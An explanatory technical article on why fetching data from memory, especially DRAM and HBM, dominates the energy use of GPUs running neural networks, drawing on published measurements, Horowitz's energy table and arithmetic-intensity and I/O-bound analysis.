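# Why memory access dominates energy use in digital AI hardware, and how in-memory and optical designs try to reduce data movement

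## How a digital chip runs a neural network

A neural network is a large collection of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a picture or a question. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many thousands of simple calculations at once. A GPU, like nearly every digital computer, stores numbers in one set of circuits and does arithmetic in another, so each number has to travel from memory to an arithmetic unit before the chip can use it. Many engineers believe this movement uses most of the electricity in AI hardware, far more than the arithmetic, and their belief has inspired designs ranging from memory chips with small processors inside them to devices that multiply with light. Whether that belief is right depends on what a network computes, in what order, and where the numbers are stored between calculations.

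### Matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table, or matrix, of numbers called weights, and passes a new list on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The lists that pass between layers are called activations, and they differ for every input. Layers also apply simple functions to individual activations, but matrix multiplication remains the central operation, according to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025).

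Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. It has four weights: 2 and 1 in the top row of its table, 3 and 4 in the bottom row. If the inputs are 5 and 6, the outputs are

2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

A circuit computes each output as a running sum. For one output, it multiplies 2 by 5 and adds the product to zero, then multiplies 1 by 6 and adds that. One multiplication with its addition is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, which counts as two floating-point operations (FLOPs). The whole example takes four MACs, and the chip has to fetch six numbers to do them, four weights and two inputs.

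A second pair of inputs, 1 and 2, passes through the same layer and produces the outputs 4 and 11. This takes four more MACs, bringing the total to eight. The number of fetches depends on whether the chip still has the weights close to the arithmetic unit. If it does, it fetches only the two new inputs, for a total of eight numbers across both pairs. If it has discarded the weights, it fetches them again, and the total is twelve.

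The difference grows quickly with size. A layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs that processes *b* input lists together needs *n*² × *b* MACs and uses *n*² weights and *n* × *b* activations. For *n* = 8,192, a realistic width for a large language model, a single input list needs about 67 million MACs and about 67 million fetched numbers, or one MAC per fetch. With 1,000 input lists, the chip can do nearly 900 MACs per fetch if it holds each weight long enough to reuse it across the lists. This ratio of operations to fetches is usually called data reuse.

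### Tokens, prefill and decode

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The reference case here is a model with 70 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, it occupies 140 gigabytes (GB). Processing one token uses almost every weight once, which requires about 70 billion MACs, or 140 billion FLOPs.

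Llama 3 is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all current language models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the weights in a transformer layer belong to a block that processes each token separately. Most of the rest belong to attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The attention block computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with all the earlier keys and uses the result to mix the earlier values.

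Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache. In Llama 3 70B, each token adds 327,680 bytes to the cache: 80 layers × 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) × 128 numbers × 2 for key and value × 2 bytes. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, compared with 140 GB for the weights.

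The model runs in two phases. In prefill it reads the whole prompt at once, so a 1,000-token prompt gives each layer 1,000 input lists to process with the same weights. In decode it generates the answer one token at a time, and it must finish each token before starting the next. The chip must therefore read all 70 billion weights, plus the KV cache, for each new token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute bound (limited by the speed of the arithmetic units) and decode as memory bound (limited by the speed of the memory).

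Operators can reduce the problem by processing several requests together in a batch. With a batch of 32, one pass over the weights yields 32 tokens, one for each request. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. But each request needs its own KV cache because its text is different. Four requests of 128,000 tokens each need about 172 GB of cache, more than the weights take up.

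### The path of one weight

A 16-bit weight used by an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, starts in the server's main memory. When the server starts the model, it copies the weights to the GPU. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the bandwidth of this link as about 64 GB a second in each direction, compared with 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second for the GPU's own memory. The weights normally cross the link only once, during loading, so the transfer adds little to the time and energy needed for each token.

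From then on the weight sits in DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor switched by one transistor. These cells are so small that DRAM can hold a whole model. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package. Its five stacks hold 80 GB, so the reference model needs at least two H100s. To read the weight, a DRAM chip connects an entire row of cells to amplifiers that detect the charge, selects the bits the processor requested, and sends them down the stack and across the package.

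The weight arrives in the L2 cache, 50 megabytes (MB) of memory on the processor chip. The cache is made of SRAM, which typically holds each bit in a loop of six transistors. SRAM is quick to read and needs no periodic recharging, but each bit takes up far more area than in DRAM, so a chip has room for only a modest amount. All of the processor's cores share the L2, so if several of them need the same weight, the chip can fetch it from DRAM just once.

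Next the weight crosses the chip to one of the cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100 has 132 of them, each with 256 kilobytes (KB) of SRAM that works as both cache and shared workspace, according to NVIDIA's Hot Chips slides. A full matrix does not fit there, so software cuts it into tiles and gives each core a few at a time. The last stop is the register file, which holds the numbers that the current instructions are using. NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide* and *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) both give its size as 256 KB per core. A tensor core, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of matrices, takes the weight and an activation from the registers, multiplies them and adds the product to a running sum.

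Other data soon overwrite the copies of the weights in SRAM, so the chip has to read them from DRAM again for the next token. The H100's registers, core memories and L2 hold roughly 120 MB in total, and the weights of a model this size take up more than a thousand times that, so they cannot all stay on the chip.

Each level of memory is faster than the one before it. *FlashSampling* (2026) lists 3.35 TB a second for the H100's HBM, about 12 for the L2 and more than 100 for the registers and SRAM inside the cores. Two H100s need about 21 milliseconds to read 140 GB of weights from HBM, but at each chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOPs a second, they would need only 0.07 milliseconds for the accompanying 140 billion FLOPs. Decoding is therefore memory bound when a model serves one request at a time, and the arithmetic units are idle for almost all of each decode step.

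### Joules, watts and TOPS/W

Engineers measure energy in joules (J) and power, the rate of using energy, in watts (W), or joules per second. A single operation on a chip uses so little energy that it is easier to measure in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ for each bit moved from HBM. At those rates, a MAC uses about 1 pJ, and fetching its 16-bit weight uses about 187 pJ.

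The energy use of language models is commonly measured in joules per token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports 33 J per token for a 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers, running on eight H100s with one request at a time. Power was 3.2 kilowatts, which implies about 97 tokens a second. These measurements cover the GPU boards, including the HBM, but not the host computer or the cooling. Spread over 70 billion MACs, 33 J comes to about 470 pJ per MAC, of which the arithmetic uses 1 pJ.

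Joules per token can mislead, because the figure normally spreads the energy used to read the prompt over the tokens of the answer. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model on an H200, a close relative of the H100, with 16 requests in a batch and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When they lengthened the answers from 10 tokens to 512, energy per token fell from 7.46 J to 0.72 J, while the energy for the whole batch rose from 1.19 kJ to 5.93 kJ.

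Chip designers more often quote TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, this equals operations per picojoule. An H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion FLOPs a second and its power limit of 700 W reaches 1.4 TOPS/W. In Yang and Armour's test, the same type of chip reached about 0.004 TOPS/W, over 300 times less, because the peak figure applies only when the arithmetic units never run short of data. TOPS/W figures for different chips are also hard to compare, because some makers count a MAC as one operation and others as two, and operations on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers take less energy than operations on 16-bit ones.

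### Two versions of the claim

Arithmetic takes little of the energy in that test, and memory is the usual explanation for the rest. That explanation can mean either that DRAM access takes most of the energy or that data movement of all kinds does, including reads from SRAM, signals along the wires across the chip, and traffic between chips.

Writers often move between a broad claim about all data movement and a narrow one about DRAM. Xu and colleagues make the broad claim cautiously, writing that for many workloads the energy per byte moved can exceed the energy per operation. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, say flatly that data movement dominates, but much of their evidence compares the energy of a single DRAM access with that of a single arithmetic operation. (Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips.) Patel and Singh also base the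 broad claim on the energy of a DRAM access. The model that Vartziotis and colleagues propose is narrow, with one term for arithmetic and one for HBM traffic. But because they fit the HBM term to measured energy, it tends to include any energy a GPU uses in its SRAM and internal wiring.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip spends 30% of its energy on DRAM, 30% on moving data within the chip, 20% on arithmetic and 20% on static power, which it draws whether or not it is doing useful work. DRAM access and on-chip data movement together then use most of the energy, but DRAM alone does not. Eliminating DRAM would save at most 30%, and reducing data movement would not directly lower static power.

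In both versions, the share of energy that goes to memory also depends on how many times the chip uses each weight it fetches. On the figures above, fetching a weight takes about 180 times as much energy as using it in one MAC. If the chip uses the weight in 1,000 MACs before discarding it, the fetch adds less than 0.2 pJ to each, which is less than the arithmetic uses.

### From the von Neumann bottleneck to the memory wall

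The idea that memory holds computers back is older than the claim about energy, and it began as a complaint about programming. In his 1977 Turing Award lecture, John Backus, who led the creation of the Fortran language, described a computer as a processor, a memory and a tube between them that carries one word of data at a time. "I propose to call this tube the von Neumann bottleneck," he said, after the mathematician John von Neumann, for whom the standard computer design is named. Wordyard's *backus liberated* (2007) reproduces the passage.

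Five years later, Backus (1982), in *Function-level computing*, acknowledged that the bottleneck blocks parallel operation, but thought it more serious that programming languages had copied it, so programs also changed memory one word at a time. His argument does not involve energy, but one remedy he described anticipated later hardware. Gyula Magó, at the University of North Carolina, was designing a machine of up to a million small cells, some of which both stored data and computed with it.

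The phrase "memory wall" comes from a short note that two computer scientists at the University of Virginia published in March 1995. Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the average time to reach a piece of data,

*t*avg = *p* × *t*c + (1 − *p*) × *t*m

where *p* is the chance of finding it in the cache, *t*c the time to read the cache and *t*m the time to read DRAM. Processors, by the estimates they used, were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM only 7%. Even if the cache failed just 1% of the time, the average access would take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average passed five cycles, a faster processor would no longer make programs run faster. They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of an end to progress.

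Their argument is about speed and does not mention energy. In a Hot Chips talk, Kruger (2008) put the two ideas into a single history, with Backus's bottleneck as "the original wall" and Wulf and McKee's as the modern one. The current form of the argument usually compares arithmetic with bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second. Ma and Patterson report that the peak 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. These figures also measure speed, not energy. Slow memory can waste energy indirectly, since an idle chip still draws static power, but that does not show that the memory itself uses most of the energy. The main evidence for that is a table of energies per operation that the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014.

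## The energy cost of fetching a bit

In Horowitz's table, a fetch from DRAM takes hundreds of times more energy than a multiplication, mostly because of the wires the data must cross. A chip uses energy whenever it changes the voltage of a wire, and longer wires take more energy. A bit fetched from DRAM crosses far more wire than a bit already in a register.

### Charging a wire

A wire on a chip behaves like a small capacitor. To change it from 0 to 1, a driver circuit pushes charge onto it until it reaches the supply voltage *V*. A wire with capacitance *C* needs a charge of *C* × *V*, and the power supply delivers that charge at voltage *V*, so the supply gives up

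*E* = *C* × *V*²

Half of this energy is stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat in the driver. When the wire goes back to 0, the stored half becomes heat as well. Each change of value, up or down, therefore uses ½*CV*² on average. A wire that keeps its value from one bit to the next uses almost no energy.

A wire's capacitance grows with its length. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a figure of about 2 picofarads per centimetre for wires on current chips. At 0.8 volts, changing the value of one millimetre of wire takes about 0.064 pJ. If the data are random, half of the wires change with each new number, so moving a 16-bit number one millimetre takes about 0.5 pJ. A MAC on an H100 takes about 1 pJ, which is enough to move its 16-bit weight about two millimetres on a chip more than 25 millimetres across. Real chips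 use more energy than this to move data, because long wires need extra amplifying circuits.

The energy per bit does not depend on speed, so a chip that sends bits twice as fast along the same wire at the same voltage draws twice the power. Engineers can save energy by shortening the wire, lowering the voltage, or arranging the data so that fewer wires change value.

In 2004, Magen and colleagues found that wires used about half of the dynamic power (the power of switching, as opposed to leakage) in the processors they studied. Ho and colleagues think the proportion has since grown, because each new generation of chips has smaller transistors but a greater total length of wire.

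### Reading SRAM

An SRAM array is a grid of cells with a wire, the wordline, along each row and a pair of wires, the bitlines, down each column. To read a row, a decoder raises the voltage of its wordline, which connects every cell in that row to its bitlines. Each cell starts to pull one of its two bitlines down. The tiny cells would take a long time to discharge the long bitlines fully, so a sense amplifier at the bottom of each column detects a small voltage difference between the two bitlines and outputs a 0 or a 1. Another set of wires then carries the selected bits out of the array.

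Nearly every step in fetching a bit charges or discharges a wire, and the wires get longer as the array gets bigger. Quadrupling the capacity of a square array doubles the length of its wordlines and bitlines. Designers avoid very long bitlines by splitting a large memory into many small arrays, but then the bits travel further between the small array and the edge of the memory. Either way, the energy per bit should grow roughly with the square root of the capacity.

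A cache also has to check whether it holds the requested data. *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage* (Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues, 2024) measured the energy of this check indirectly on an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU before the H100. Reading 32 bytes from a core's SRAM took 107 pJ when the SRAM served as cache and 82 pJ when it served as workspace, which software addresses directly. The paper attributes the difference to the cache's tag check. Reading 32 bytes from the shared L2 took about 370 pJ. The L2 is some 200 times larger than one core's memory, but a read takes only 3.4 times as much energy as a read from the core's cache, so the square-root rule overstates the growth here. The rule covers only the energy used in wires, and a GPU's memory access also uses energy in other ways that depend little on memory size.

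### Reading DRAM, step by step

Ho and colleagues list 0.01 pJ for storing a bit in a DRAM cell and about 5 pJ for accessing it, so almost all of the energy goes to access. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, model the access energy of high-bandwidth memory as the sum of four parts. They built the model to design a memory with a shorter data path and checked it against a published figure of 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, the memory in NVIDIA's H200.

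The read begins when the memory controller, a circuit on the processor, sends an activate command. The DRAM chip raises one wordline, and every cell in the row shares its charge with its bitline. The charge is so small that it barely changes the bitline's voltage, so a sense amplifier has to detect and magnify the change. The row of amplifiers then holds the whole row of data. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that activation takes 0.18 pJ per bit, assuming the processor is streaming, or reading long runs of neighbouring data. A program that read only a tenth as much of each open row would use ten times as much activation energy per bit, 1.8 pJ. A processor running a language model reads the weights in order, so it comes close to streaming.

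A read command then selects some columns from the open row. Their bits travel across the die to a strip at its centre, using 0.2 pJ per bit for each millimetre, about three times the bare-wire figure above. DRAM's higher voltage, around 1.1 volts, accounts for some of the difference, and the circuits that drive the wires probably account for the rest.

The bits enter through-silicon vias (TSVs) at the central strip. These vertical wires pass through the stacked dies, and each layer adds 0.148 pJ per bit. At the bottom of the stack, a base die sends the bits to the processor over short wires in the package, which adds another 0.25 pJ per bit. Once the controller has finished with the row, a precharge command closes it and returns the bitlines to their starting voltage.

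Activation and the interface use 0.43 of the 3.44 pJ, which leaves about 3 pJ for moving the bit through the wires between the open row and the edge of the stack. For example, a bit that passes through eight layers would use 1.2 pJ in the TSVs, and the remaining 1.8 pJ would carry it across nine millimetres of wire on the die. In older work that Adiletta and colleagues cite, internal movement takes a somewhat smaller share, 74% of the energy of streaming reads, while the interface takes 14% and activation 12%.

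### Measurements on 36 HBM2 chips

Manufacturers keep the electrical details of HBM secret, so models like this one rest on published floorplans and estimates. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, measured real chips instead. They used 36 stacks of HBM2, an older generation than the H100's memory, mounted on 18 boards whose reprogrammable processors could send the memory any sequence of commands. They repeated a single kind of command for 30 minutes, until the temperature settled, and averaged the current over the last minute.

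An idle HBM stack drew 273 milliamperes (mA). Opening and closing rows as fast as the standard allows raised this only to 310 mA. Continuous writing drew 1,982 mA and continuous reading 2,881 mA. Refresh, which restores the leaking charge in every cell about 30 times a second, drew 697 mA even with commands issued back to back, far more often than a working memory needs them. An earlier study found that refresh drew the most current of any operation in ordinary flat DRAM chips. HBM differs because it sends data over many more wires at once.

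The tests read data at 614 gigabits a second and 1.2 volts, so a current of 2,881 mA is 5.6 pJ per bit. At half the data rate, the current fell to about half and the energy per bit changed by only a few per cent, as expected from the wire formula at constant voltage.

Olgun and colleagues also found that the energy of a read depends strongly on the data. Inside the stack, data travel on more wires at a lower speed than on the pins, with four wires on the DRAM die feeding each pin. If a pin sends 0101 twice, it changes value with every bit, but each of the four internal wires carries the same value both times and does not switch. If the pin sends 0110 and then 1001, it switches less often, but all four internal wires change. That pattern drew 3,556 mA, the highest reading of the test, against at most 2,874 mA for patterns that left the internal wires still. With no switching anywhere, the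 current was 1,718 mA. The same read can therefore use 3.4 or 6.9 pJ per bit, depending on the data.

Distance also affected the current. Reads from two of the four groups of memory banks drew 8.1% more current than reads from the other two, in line with published designs in which those groups have a longer route to the central strip. The team found no difference above 1% between channels or between the two halves of the stack, so height in the stack seems to matter little. This may be because each TSV is one continuous line, and sending a bit charges the whole line wherever the bit starts. If so, Adiletta and colleagues' charge per layer would depend on how tall the stack is, not on which layer holds the data.

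Simulators can differ widely from these measurements. For a trace of memory commands from a small Llama model generating text, with random data, the simulator DRAMSim3 predicted about 2.2 W, but the real chips drew 4.2 W. Olgun and colleagues used the measurements to build a model with separate terms for switching on the TSVs and on the die's internal wires. Its average error was 5.2% for the same kind of workload.

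HBM4 doubles the width of the interface to 2,048 bits and lowers the voltages. The main projection for its energy use is 6.24 to 6.73 pJ per bit, depending on speed. That saves 3.7% to 9.5% compared with HBM3E at the same speed, and between nothing and 6% at HBM4's full speed. The saving is small because the voltage falls most on the pins, which use only a small part of the energy, and much less in the core of the chip, where most of the wire is. The projection scales up currents from HBM2 because no public HBM4 measurements exist, and better manufacturing could bring the real figure down. Still, the projection gives little reason to expect a large drop from the new standard alone.

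### Horowitz's table

Horowitz presented his numbers in February 2014 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, in a talk about computing's energy problem. They are for 45-nanometre chips, which had entered production several years earlier.

| Operation on a 45 nm chip | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
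| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| 64-bit read from an 8 KB cache | 10 |
| 64-bit read from a 32 KB cache | 20 |
| 64-bit read from a 1 MB cache | 100 |
| 64-bit read from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |

The cache entries follow the square-root rule closely. From 8 KB to 32 KB, capacity grows fourfold and energy doubles. From 8 KB to 1 MB, capacity grows 128-fold and energy grows tenfold, close to the square root of 128, which is about 11.

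The table's DRAM entry comes to 20 to 40 pJ per bit, so fetching a 16-bit number would take 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying it. A 32-bit fetch takes at least 6,500 times as much energy as a 32-bit integer addition, but that ratio has little relevance to neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications.

DRAM access used so much energy partly because of the link to the processor. In his earlier talk *Why Design Must Change*, Horowitz put DRAM at about 30 pJ per bit, of which 15 to 20 pJ went to the input and output circuits. He pointed out that Intel, IBM and Rambus had all demonstrated links that needed less than 3 pJ. There was therefore room to reduce the link's energy use.

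In the talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024), one of the designers of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), drew a different lesson from Horowitz's 2014 figures, arguing that control logic, SRAM and registers dominate the energy of matrix arithmetic in conventional processors. An 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ, but reading the registers takes about 6 pJ and controlling the instruction takes 20 to 40 pJ, none of which involves DRAM.

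### Why the parts improved at different rates

In 2021 Google engineers compared Horowitz's figures with those for 7-nanometre chips. Energy per operation had fallen by a factor of 2.6 on average, but very unevenly. It fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4 for SRAM reads, less than 2 for wires per unit of length, and 6.3 for DRAM accesses (McLellan, 2021, *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*).

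Arithmetic circuits benefit most directly from smaller transistors, which have less capacitance to charge. For decades they gained even more from falling voltage. Under the scaling rules that Robert Dennard set out in 1974, chip makers lowered the supply voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it fell with the cube of the dimensions. This scaling ended around 2004. Lowering the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on makes it leak more current when it is off. Once leakage became too high, the threshold voltage stopped falling, and the supply voltage could not fall much either.

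The capacitance of a wire per millimetre hardly changes from one generation to the next, so only a lower voltage reduces the energy needed to send a bit a given distance. Lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.7 volts, for example, cuts *V*² by a factor of 1.65, which is consistent with the less than twofold improvement in wire energy. Shorter wires also use less energy, but AI chips have not become smaller. Designers fill the space saved by smaller transistors with more arithmetic units, so data still have to cross the whole die.

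SRAM has both problems. A read spends much of its energy on wordlines and bitlines, and the cells have shrunk more slowly than other circuits, so these wires are longer than they would otherwise be. According to McLellan's summary, SRAM at 7 nanometres holds about a fifth as much data per square millimetre as ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given. Three years later, Jouppi gave a rougher estimate that computation had become about three times cheaper since 2014 while SRAM had stayed about the same.

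DRAM improved so much because its packaging changed. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) replaced long traces on a circuit board with short, wide connections inside one package, which removed most of the link energy that Horowitz had criticized. Dividing his 20 to 40 pJ per bit by 6.3 gives roughly 3 to 6 pJ, close to current figures for HBM stacks. Manufacturers can make this change only once, and the modest HBM4 projection suggests that they already have most of the gain.

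The energy gap between DRAM access and arithmetic has therefore narrowed since 2014, by about half if one combines Google's DRAM figure with Jouppi's estimate for computation. The gap between SRAM access and arithmetic has widened.

### Measured energy inside a GPU

Antepara and colleagues (2025) measured the energy these operations use on working GPUs, with small test programs that each stress one part of the chip. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model for predicting the energy use of language models, lists Antepara's results for the A100. One FLOP of 16-bit matrix arithmetic takes 0.70 pJ, so a MAC, which is two FLOPs, takes 1.4 pJ. The last column compares the energy of fetching a 16-bit weight with that of a MAC.

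| Read from | pJ per byte | pJ per bit | Energy of a 16-bit weight, in MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level SRAM in the core | 12.7 | 1.6 | 18 |
| L2 cache | 37.7 | 4.7 | 54 |
| HBM | 104.9 | 13.1 | 150 |

Even a weight already in the core's own SRAM takes 18 times as much energy to read as to use once. The 0.70 pJ figure applies only to the tensor cores, and a FLOP on the GPU's ordinary vector units takes 13 pJ. When a tensor core multiplies by zeros that pad a block, the energy drops to 0.37 pJ per FLOP because fewer wires change value.

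Karfakis and colleagues count the traffic at each level separately, so the energy to fetch a weight from HBM also includes moving it through L2 and the core's SRAM. The total is about 155 pJ per byte, or 310 pJ for a 16-bit weight, which is about the energy of 220 MACs.

Their model offers a partial check on these numbers. It predicts how many bytes and FLOPs a program needs, multiplies each count by its measured energy and adds the GPU's idle power, with no adjustment to fit language models. On a single A100, its predictions differed from the measured energy by an average of 3.4% for inference and 4.4% for training. Its traffic predictions differed from the GPU's counters by an average of 3.3%. Errors in the coefficients could still offset each other, so the check supports the numbers as a set better than any one of them.

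Delestrac and colleagues obtained lower figures on the same type of GPU: 0.4 pJ per bit for a first-level cache read, 1.4 for L2 and 8.2 for HBM. They wanted a lower bound, so they added parallel threads until the energy per access stopped falling. For the first-level cache, this reduced it from 1,600 pJ with one thread to 107 pJ with 1,024. They also subtracted the fixed energy of switching the memory on, and ran the chip at 1,065 MHz. Antepara's figures apply at 1,410 MHz, where the chip normally needs a higher voltage. The two teams' figures differ by a factor of 1.6 for HBM but more than 3 for SRAM, so the energy of on-chip reads is less certain than that of HBM reads.

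The H100 energy coefficients that Vartziotis and colleagues use come from the same measurements by Antepara's team. They are 26% lower than the A100's for matrix arithmetic and 11% lower for HBM access.

### Why HBM has several prices

Published figures for reading HBM range from about 3.5 to 13 pJ per bit, mainly because they cover different lengths of the path the data travels. Differences between memory generations explain little of the range.

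| pJ per bit | Memory | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | HBM3e, used by Adiletta and colleagues | Activation, wires inside the stack and the interface, for streaming reads |
| 6.2–6.7 | HBM4, projected by Olgun and colleagues | The whole stack, with standby power, refresh and frequent row openings |
| 8.2 | HBM2 on an A100, lower bound by Delestrac and colleagues | The stack plus the GPU's controllers |
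| 11.7–13.1 | H100 and A100, from Antepara and colleagues | The stack plus all the GPU's overhead for each access |

The estimate rises from 3.4 to between 6 and 7 pJ per bit when everything the stack does is counted. Olgun and colleagues modelled a demanding pattern in which the processor opens a random row, reads only four blocks from it and closes it again, so activation adds much more energy per bit than it does in streaming. Their figure also includes the stack's standby power. On H200 GPUs, memory power divided by read rate is about 6.9 pJ per bit, which supports the higher estimate.

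The increase to 12 or 13 pJ comes from the processor side. Karfakis and colleagues split the A100's 13.1 pJ into 4.6 pJ for the DRAM and 8.5 pJ of on-chip overhead, which they do not itemise. Delestrac and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between their result and published figures for HBM2 alone, and attributed it to the DRAM and cache controllers. The wires between those controllers and the L2 cache must also use some energy.

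The energy attributed to memory can depend on where the meter is placed, even when the total stays the same. In Olgun and colleagues' tests, reading drew 45% more current than writing, although the data travel the same distance. The memory drives the wires to the processor during a read, but the processor drives them during a write, so a meter on the memory misses part of the energy used by every write.

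For the reference model, one pass over the weights moves 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. That takes 3.9 J at 3.44 pJ per bit, 7.5 J at 6.7 pJ, and 13.1 J at the H100's 11.68 pJ. The matching arithmetic takes 0.07 J, so memory access uses far more energy at any of these figures when a pass produces just one token. The choice of per-bit figure matters much more when estimating what a new memory could save. A DRAM stack that used no energy would remove only 4.6 of the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit, and the GPU would still use the other 8.5.

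Moving the memory further away increases the energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues estimate that the same GPU would need 18.5 pJ per bit with GDDR7, a fast DRAM mounted on the circuit board, and 24.0 pJ with low-power LPDDR5X chips behind a switch. The LPDDR5X chips use 5.0 pJ per bit, hardly more than HBM, but the link and the switch add 10.5 pJ.

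## How much data each operation needs

A chip can fetch a number from DRAM once and then use it once or a thousand times. If a program fetches *d* bytes from DRAM for each MAC it performs, the energy per MAC is

*E* = *e*mac + *d* × *e*byte

where *e*mac is the energy of the arithmetic and *e*byte the energy of fetching one byte. At 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit, the H100 has an *e*mac of 1.04 pJ and an *e*byte of 93.4 pJ. The hardware sets both of these, while *d* depends mostly on the program. The two terms are equal when *d* is 0.011 bytes, or one byte for every 90 MACs. A program that fetches more than that spends most of this energy on memory, and a program that fetches less spends most of it on arithmetic.

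Engineers usually use the inverse of *d*, FLOPs per byte, which they call arithmetic intensity. The H100's break-even point is then 180 FLOPs per byte, which a 16-bit weight reaches when the chip uses it in 180 MACs per fetch. Choi's *A Roofline Model of Energy* describes programs and machines in these terms, with a time and an energy for each operation and each word moved. A machine also has a break-even point for time, at which its arithmetic units and its memory both run at full speed. For the H100, that is 989 trillion FLOPs per second divided by 3.35 TB per second, or 295 FLOPs per byte.

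*Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) explains that making a program faster also tends to make it more efficient when the time balance is higher than the energy balance. The H100 meets this condition. A memory-bound program can spend more energy on arithmetic than on DRAM, as one at 240 FLOPs per byte does on the H100.

The equation has no term for static power, which adds energy in proportion to running time, or for traffic between the levels of on-chip memory.

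### Matrix-vector and matrix-matrix multiplication

When a model generates text for one user, each layer multiplies its weight matrix by a single list of activations (matrix-vector multiplication), so each weight takes part in only one MAC per token. With 16-bit weights, *d* is 2 bytes and a MAC takes about 188 pJ, of which 187 pJ goes to the fetch. Reordering the operations or using a somewhat larger cache doesn't help much, because the chip does not need a weight again until the next token.

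Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ MACs but involves only 3*n*² different numbers, so one read from memory could supply many MACs, depending on the order of the computation. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) starts from a naive program that computes the output one row at a time. Each row requires the whole second matrix, so if that matrix does not fit on the chip, the program reads it *n* times. The resulting *n*³ reads amount to one per MAC, the same as in matrix-vector multiplication.

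A program can reduce DRAM accesses to 2*n*³/*b* + 2*n*² by cutting the matrices into *b* × *b* blocks that fit on the chip and finishing one block before starting the next. For *n* = 8,192 and *b* = 1,000, it makes about 450 times fewer accesses than the naive program, with the same number of MACs.

Pedram and colleagues estimated that a DRAM access often takes a hundred times as much energy as a local memory access. On-chip memories therefore have to satisfy more than 99% of requests before DRAM stops dominating the memory system's energy use, which is why they wanted DRAM to stay idle, or "dark", almost all the time.

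### The least traffic a cache allows

In 1981, Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung found a limit on how much blocking can reduce data movement. They treated a computation as a game played with pebbles on a diagram of its operations. *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited* (Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues, 2019) describes the game in detail. A red pebble marks a number held in the small fast memory, and a blue pebble marks one held in the large slow memory. The player has only *S* red pebbles and can compute a result only when all its inputs have red pebbles. Loading a number puts a red pebble on a blue one, storing it does the reverse, and the aim is to finish with as few loads and stores as possible. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least some constant times *n*³/√*S* loads and stores.

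*A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (Smith, Lowery and colleagues, 2017) later proved that the constant is 2. The proof divides a program into stretches of 2*S* reads each. At the start of a stretch, the fast memory holds at most *S* numbers, and the reads bring in 2*S* more, so the stretch can use at most 3*S* different numbers.

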